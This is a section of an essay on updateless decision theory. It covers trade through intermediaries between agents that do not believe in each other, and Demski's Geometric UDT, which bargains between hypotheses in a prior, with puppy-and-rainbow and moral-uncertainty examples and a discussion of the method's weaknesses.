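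Even would like Odd to pay the dollar, but Odd knows that Even doesn't exist and so has nothing to gain from paying. Now add an agent C that hasn't worked out the digit and gives each of the other two a 50% chance of existing. Odd and Even both know that C exists. Even can offer to pay C to represent it, and C can then make a deal with Odd.

Garrabrant gives no prices, so the ones here are made up. C does Odd a favour that costs C $2 and is worth $2 to Odd, and Even promises C $10. Odd pays $1 and gets the $2 favour. C gives up $2 for a 50% chance of $10, so it expects to gain $3. Even would pay $10 and get $1,000.

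Other prices would work too. Let c be the probability C assigns to Even's existence. Odd wants more than $1 from C, so C wants more than 1/c dollars from Even. Even will pay up to $1,000, so some set of prices suits all three if c is above one in a thousand.

The three agents need different beliefs. C has to assign some probability to Even's existence and predict that Even would keep its promise. Even has to believe that C would approach Odd and that Odd would respond, because Even's $1,000 depends on what Omega predicts about Odd. Odd only has to believe that C exists and does the favour if and only if C predicts that Odd will pay, so Odd can still assign zero probability to Even's existence.

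Garrabrant calls this a minor observation, but it weakens a condition that looked strict. An agent won't trade directly with a counterpart to which it assigns zero probability, however large the benefit. Odd and Even don't need common support with each other to trade through C, as long as C takes both of them seriously and both believe in C.

C, however, pays $2 and never gets its $10, because Even never existed. Anyone who knew the digit would say C had made a losing bet. C can answer that it would profit from making the same deal over many different digits, since about half would be even. But the deal also requires C to stay ignorant of this digit, or at least not to act on it. If C works out the digit before doing the favour and decides using its posterior, it will keep its $2, and Odd, foreseeing this, will keep its dollar.

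Longer chains are possible but expensive. Suppose Even can reach Odd only through several intermediaries, and each of them thinks there is a 50% chance that the party supposed to pay it exists. Each will want at least twice what it hands on. With nine intermediaries, Even has to pay at least $512. With ten, it has to pay at least $1,024, which is more than it would get from Omega.

In a special case that Garrabrant mentions, C is an earlier agent that becomes Odd or Even when it works out the digit. Negotiations may then be easier, since all three have the same goals. C needs no fee, because a policy of paying is worth

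0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $1 = $499.50

by its own reckoning. But C can't reward Odd either, because C no longer exists when Odd has to choose. Odd pays only if C has somehow bound it to, or if Odd is updateless.

So the special case is the updateless policy again, seen as a settlement that an earlier self arranges between its possible later selves. Any uncertain agent can see its own policy as a settlement, because its prior contains several hypotheses about the world, different policies suit different hypotheses, and it has to choose one policy for all of them.

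### Bargaining inside one prior

An ordinary updateless agent makes that choice by weighting each hypothesis by its prior probability. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) sketches an alternative and credits it to Garrabrant and the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor. The agent splits its prior into hypotheses, treats them as parties to a bargain, and works out which policy they would agree on, for example under the Nash bargaining solution. That policy is Pareto-optimal, so it is also the best policy under some fixed set of weights on the hypotheses. But the bargain determines those weights, so the two outcomes of a fair coin need not be weighted equally.

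Demski admits that this fits a single counterfactual mugging badly, because the side of the coin on which the agent pays loses and the other side has nothing to offer it. He asks the reader to imagine the mugging as part of a larger bargain, and gives a toy calculation. The agent starts with $500, and Omega will come five times about the same coin toss, on the usual terms of $100 against $10,000. If the two sides don't reach a bargain, each gets nothing, so the Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of what the agent ends up with on each side. The last column, added here, gives the ordinary average.

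| Times the agent pays | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 | $500 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 | $5,450 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 | $10,400 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 | $15,350 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 | $20,300 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 | $25,250 |

An agent that maximizes the average pays all five times and ends up with nothing if the coin lands tails. An agent that maximizes the product pays twice and then stops. An agent that used a fixed probability for heads would always pay if that probability was above 1 in 101 and never pay if it was below. Paying twice would be as good as any other choice only at exactly 1 in 101, so under the bargain the agent acts almost as if a fair coin were certain to land tails.

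The answer depends heavily on the assumption that both sides get nothing if they don't agree. A more natural assumption is that the agent keeps its $500 if there is no deal. With that disagreement point, every payment leaves the tails side worse off than no deal, so the agent never pays. Demski calls the analysis hand-wavy and lists a proper version as an open problem.

One commenter objected that an agent cannot both keep the strategic advantages of not updating and avoid being stuck with its prior forever. Demski answered that the agent could get some of both by accepting the offer some of the time. The commenter replied that it still has to choose one or the other each time. The table supports both points. Paying twice gets the agent a good part of what it could have had on heads and leaves it with $300 on tails, but on tails it gets nothing for either payment.

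### Geometric UDT

Demski turned the sketch into a definition the next year. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) gives an explicit model of some of the ideas of Macé and colleagues about revising a prior. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Π [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π_b)],

where the product runs over all the hypotheses Hᵢ in its prior. E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the utility that the agent expects from policy π if Hᵢ is true. The policy π_b is what the agent falls back on if there is no bargain. Each factor is therefore what one hypothesis gains from the bargain, and the whole is the product from the Nash bargaining solution.

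Demski sets the disagreement point, or BATNA, to what an agent that updates would do. That agent might follow evidential decision theory with its posterior, or it might use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acting as if it were true. Either way, a hypothesis has more influence on the fallback policy once the evidence favours it. If the bargain leaves no hypothesis below its disagreement point, the agent expects to do at least as well as if it had updated, whichever hypothesis is true.

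The bargaining is a metaphor, since hypotheses cannot negotiate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make this point about a method similar to Demski's, in which a person who is unsure which moral theory is right lets the theories bargain. There is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree, so someone has to choose a disagreement point. They consider using the worst outcome by each theory's standards, drawing lots for which theory decides, or doing nothing. Demski's fallback has the advantage that the agent could carry it out.

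### Nosy neighbours

Demski's main example is again the system that gives even odds to people valuing puppies or rainbows. It is superintelligent and will learn which within three seconds of being switched on. It is either in "puppy-world", where it can make 90 units' worth of puppies, or in "rainbow-world", where it can make 100 units' worth of rainbows. *Geometric UDT* compares the four possible policies in two versions of the problem.

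| Policy | Expected value if only the actual world counts | Expected value if both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world | 0 | 95 |
| Make puppies in puppy-world and rainbows in rainbow-world | 95 | 95 |

As before, an updateless system makes whatever turns out to be valuable in the first version and only rainbows in the second.

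The hypotheses in the second version are the nosy neighbours, a name Demski takes from Diffractor. They can value one world according to what happens in another, even if nobody believes the other world is real, because puppy-world may contain facts about what the system would have done in rainbow-world. Someone in puppy-world might simulate rainbow-world in detail, for example. Mathematics alone may be enough, since it includes a description of both worlds somewhere. A person already has nosy values if they value puppy-like patterns in the Game of Life, a simple mathematical system of cells on a grid, and count every pattern the rules allow.

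The dependence can also be indirect. Omega might simulate rainbow-world from inside puppy-world and create or destroy puppies according to what it sees. A system that cared only about the puppies in its own world would then have to care about its policy in rainbow-world.

An agent could avoid the problem by giving every nosy hypothesis a probability of zero. Demski rejects this because human values may well be nosy. One commenter proposed telling the system to match only the values it finds in its own world. That would work in the puppy example, but the agent would also lose any direct interest in other worlds, which is one of the reasons for trading across them.

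### When there is something to trade

To see what the bargain does, the nosy version has to be broken down by hypothesis.

| Policy | Worth if puppies are valuable | Worth if rainbows are valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 |
| Make puppies in one world and rainbows in the other | 90 | 100 |

An agent that updates makes puppies in puppy-world and rainbows in rainbow-world, so the disagreement point is 90 on the puppy hypothesis and 100 on the rainbow hypothesis. No policy improves on both numbers. To get more than 90 on the puppy hypothesis, the system would have to turn some rainbow-making into puppy-making, and would then get less than 100 on the rainbow hypothesis, and the same holds in reverse.

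Demski writes that the puppy-maximiser might make some rainbows in exchange for some puppies from the rainbow-maximiser. In his example, neither would gain from this trade, because resources are equally good for making puppies in both worlds. The method still prevents the all-rainbow policy, which would leave the puppy hypothesis 90 units below its disagreement point, but it does so by falling back on updating.

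In a constructed variant, the hypotheses can gain from trade. Suppose puppy-world can produce 60 units of puppies or 100 of rainbows, and rainbow-world can produce 90 units of puppies or 50 of rainbows. Each world is better at producing what is valuable under the other hypothesis. An agent that updates gets 60 if puppies are valuable and 50 if rainbows are. If it instead makes rainbows in puppy-world and puppies in rainbow-world, it gets 90 if puppies are valuable and 100 if rainbows are. The gains are 30 and 50, and no other policy gives a product of gains higher than this one's 1,500.

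An ordinary updateless agent would make the same exchange at even odds, but the two methods differ when the odds are uneven. If the prior gives the puppy hypothesis 70%, the ordinary agent makes puppies in both worlds, which is worth 150 if puppies are valuable and nothing if rainbows are. Bargaining between the hypotheses still gives 90 and 100, where the product of the gains is highest.

Demski also offers a version that raises each gain to the power of that hypothesis's prior probability. At 70%, this version still makes puppies in rainbow-world, but also uses a fifth of puppy-world's resources for puppies. The result is 102 if puppies are valuable and 80 if rainbows are.

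An ordinary updateless agent would be willing to choose that last policy only if it assigned the puppy hypothesis a probability of exactly 62.5%. Demski calls the probabilities that would justify the bargain a "fair prior". The agent acts on this prior while still believing its "honest prior", which gives the puppy hypothesis 70% here. His reason is that acting on the honest prior may lead the agent to ignore the true hypothesis completely, even when the evidence for it is overwhelming, as the all-puppy policy does in rainbow-world.

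The formula also needs a condition that Demski leaves out. A commenter noticed that two negative gains multiply to a positive number. In the original example, a system that made nothing would be 90 units below the disagreement point on one hypothesis and 100 below it on the other, for a product of 9,000. Without the extra condition, the formula ranks making nothing above every sensible policy. As the commenter said, the problem is easy to assume away by considering only policies that leave no hypothesis below its disagreement point.

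### Opposed hypotheses

Demski raises a more serious problem himself. Suppose that the prior in the constructed variant also includes two hypotheses about statues. On one of them statues are the only good thing, and on the other they are the only bad thing, to exactly the same degree. Whatever the agent does about statues, one of these hypotheses gains only if the other loses. If the agent exchanges puppies for rainbows and leaves statues alone, the product of the gains is

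30 × 50 × 0 × 0 = 0.

Doing nothing also gives zero, so the method ranks a clear improvement no higher than no improvement. A commenter asked whether a single conflicting pair is enough to cause this, and Demski answered that it is, unless he had made a mistake. Weighting by probability does not help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The statue hypotheses have this effect even if the agent puts the odds at a billion to one against them.

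One could repair this case by leaving any hypothesis that cannot gain out of the product, while still holding it at its disagreement point. Nearly opposed pairs would still be a problem, because they may be able to gain a tiny amount. The product depends on proportional changes in gains, so the agent would give up almost half the gain on the rainbow hypothesis to double a tiny gain elsewhere.

If the prior is so broad that every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy can improve on the disagreement point for anyone. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, which tends to produce very broad sets of hypotheses. He suggests that the policy might need to be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values, but he does not say how to choose this coalition.

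### How finely to split the prior

A prior does not determine how to divide it into hypotheses, but the result of the bargain depends on the division. In the constructed variant with even odds, splitting the puppy hypothesis into two identical copies makes the plain product count the gain on that hypothesis twice. The agent then uses a sixth of puppy-world's resources for puppies, and the results change from 90 and 100 to 100 and about 83, although the agent's beliefs are the same.

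The version with probabilities as powers avoids this problem. When a hypothesis is split into two copies, each has half of the original probability, so the product of their factors equals the original factor. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that bargaining among moral theories has the same property if each theory's gain is raised to the power of the person's credence in it. Demski claims only that the powers make his method less dependent on how hypotheses are divided. He is right not to claim more, because the powers don't help when an agent splits a hypothesis into parts that differ.

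The original counterfactual mugging shows this. An agent that updates refuses to pay, so the disagreement point is zero. If the agent treats "Omega has tossed a fair coin" as a single hypothesis, a policy of paying gains $4,950 on average, so the agent pays. If it treats heads and tails as two hypotheses, the policy loses $100 on tails, which is below the disagreement point, so the agent refuses. Weighting the gains by probability makes no difference.

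Under the formula, how updateless the agent is depends on how its prior is divided into hypotheses. If the whole prior is one hypothesis, the agent is an ordinary updateless agent. If every possible world is its own hypothesis, the agent can never accept a loss in one world for a gain in another, unless another part of its policy makes up for the loss. Demski wants an agent that pays Omega but also learns what people value, so he needs a division that puts both outcomes of the coin flip in the same hypothesis but puppies and rainbows in different ones. The proposal doesn't include a rule for finding such a division.

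The size of the decision matters as well. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny gives equal credence to two moral theories and faces two choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to reduce extinction risk or to help homeless people. On the first theory, the choice about money matters far more than the choice about killing, and on the second the reverse holds.

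| Jenny's actions | Worth on theory 1 | Worth on theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, Jenny should toss a fair coin for each, which gives an average result of 0 on both theories. If they bargain over both choices together, she should let two die and reduce the risk of extinction, which is worth 9 on both theories. An ideal updateless agent chooses its whole policy at once and so gets the better result, but a real agent has to break its policy into manageable pieces and may lose most of the gains.

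### Whether rainbows were right all along

Some readers doubted that the all-rainbow policy needed fixing. One commenter accepted Demski's assumptions and argued that if the values under each hypothesis don't depend on which world the system is in, the system has no reason to find out and should make rainbows, because they take fewer resources to make. On this view, the policy looks wrong only because real people are not simply 50% sure of each answer. They want a system that follows a good process for finding out what is valuable, and a properly built system would do so.

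Demski replied that the answer depends on what the 50% stands for. If it is the best description of what people want, he agrees that the system should make rainbows. If it expresses people's uncertainty about their own true values, they would want the system to pursue whichever values are true, and he thinks Geometric UDT approximates this well. The commenter answered that the hypotheses are still nosy. If people want rainbows everywhere, including in worlds where people value puppies, learning which world is actual still gains nothing on average.

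In a draft of his reply, Demski partly accepts this, agreeing that the case for tying the system's values to people's own relies on the hypotheses not being nosy. But he calls the all-rainbow policy an avoidable catastrophe if people turn out to love puppies, and maintains that Geometric UDT is better by people's true values, whatever these are.

That last claim holds only for some comparisons. Compared with updating, the bargain is at least as good on both hypotheses. Compared with making rainbows everywhere, it gives 90 instead of 0 if puppies are valuable, but 100 instead of 200 if rainbows are. Someone sure to be disappointed by one of the two policies might still prefer the bargain because it is less risky, but they would have to defend that as a preference about risk.

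Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that maximising the product of gains, with credences as powers, is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of the gain, so it amounts to risk aversion about which theory is true. They are not convinced that this kind of aversion is desirable. Suppose someone splits a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare because they are unsure which matters more. If each theory values money spent on its cause at a constant rate, the method ranks this split equally with tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving the whole budget to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their giving would accept the coin toss. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected value.

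Demski thinks the crux is whether an agent should always maximise its explicit estimate of expected utility. For a single agent that trusts its prior, the commenter's argument seems stronger. The bargain is easier to defend when the agent suspects its prior is wrong, and Demski says his whole discussion of uncertain values can be restated in terms of uncertainty about which prior is correct.

### Two agents with different lists of hypotheses

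Demski's method is for one agent. The rest of this section uses his formula to infer what the method would do for two agents with different priors. Demski does not draw these conclusions himself.

Two agents, A and B, have priors that contain the same hypotheses with different probabilities. A gives the puppy hypothesis 70% and B gives it 30%, and each controls a separate system that faces the constructed variant. If they are ordinary updateless agents, A makes only puppies and B makes only rainbows. If both maximise the plain product of gains, both make rainbows in puppy-world and puppies in rainbow-world. If they instead raise each hypothesis's gain to the power of its probability, B still does this, and A differs only in using a fifth of puppy-world's resources for puppies. In the last two cases, each could predict the other quite well without knowing the other's probabilities.

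However, the agreement depends on both systems soon learning from evidence which world they are in, which gives them the same fallback policy and disagreement point. Acausal traders who disagree about agents in silent regions never get such evidence. An agent that updates will keep acting on its original probabilities there, so A and B will start from different disagreement points, and the bargain the method produces will reflect their original disagreement.

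Now suppose A's list is longer than B's. In an earlier example, A could gain 8 units by trading with B, but its prior assigned 1% to a world where an agent called L gives A 2,000 units if A's policy is never to help agents like B. An ordinary updateless A refuses to trade. Under Geometric UDT, A starts from what it would do if it updated. If it would then trade with B, which it has good reason to expect will reciprocate, refusing would leave A 8 units worse off on the hypothesis that they share a world. The method doesn't allow that loss, so A trades, and a hypothesis B has never thought of no longer stops it from helping B.

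The same rule has the opposite effect on trades that only updateless agents make. Suppose only A exists in W1, only B exists in W2, and each assigns the other's world probability 0.8. If A treats the two worlds as a single hypothesis, giving its unit to B's goals in the trade raises its expected total from 0.2 to 0.8. An A that updates keeps the unit. Now suppose A's prior also includes a third world, where some agent rewards A for a policy of keeping the unit. A already gets this reward under its fallback policy and would lose it by trading, so the third hypothesis blocks the deal.

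Under Geometric UDT, any reward in the third world is enough to stop A from trading, however improbable that world is. An ordinary updateless A that gave it a probability of one in a billion would still trade unless the reward was more than about 600 million units. Demski hoped that bargaining would limit the influence of "greedy" hypotheses such as Lizard World, but it gives them a veto when the reward is for acting as an updating agent would.

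A and B can also disagree about how to split a prior into hypotheses. If A treats W1 and W2 as one hypothesis and B treats them as two, A is willing to give up its unit but B isn't, because giving up B's unit would be a pure loss on the hypothesis that W2 is real. If A fails to foresee this, it gives up its unit and gets nothing in return. A counterpart of a Geometric UDT agent therefore has to predict which hypotheses the agent considers, how it groups them, and what it would do if it updated. Even if both agents adopt Demski's idea of a winning coalition, they may include different hypotheses in the coalition.

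An intermediary, C, might help when the lists differ. Suppose B can offer favours only in a kind of world that A's prior leaves out. If C's prior includes both that kind of world and the ones A recognises, C could accept B's favours there and reward A in a world that A believes in, as in the case of Odd and Even. A and B must both have thought of C for this to work. If C uses Demski's method, it must also treat the two kinds of world as parts of one hypothesis, because otherwise its loss in the world where it rewards A would rule out the deal.
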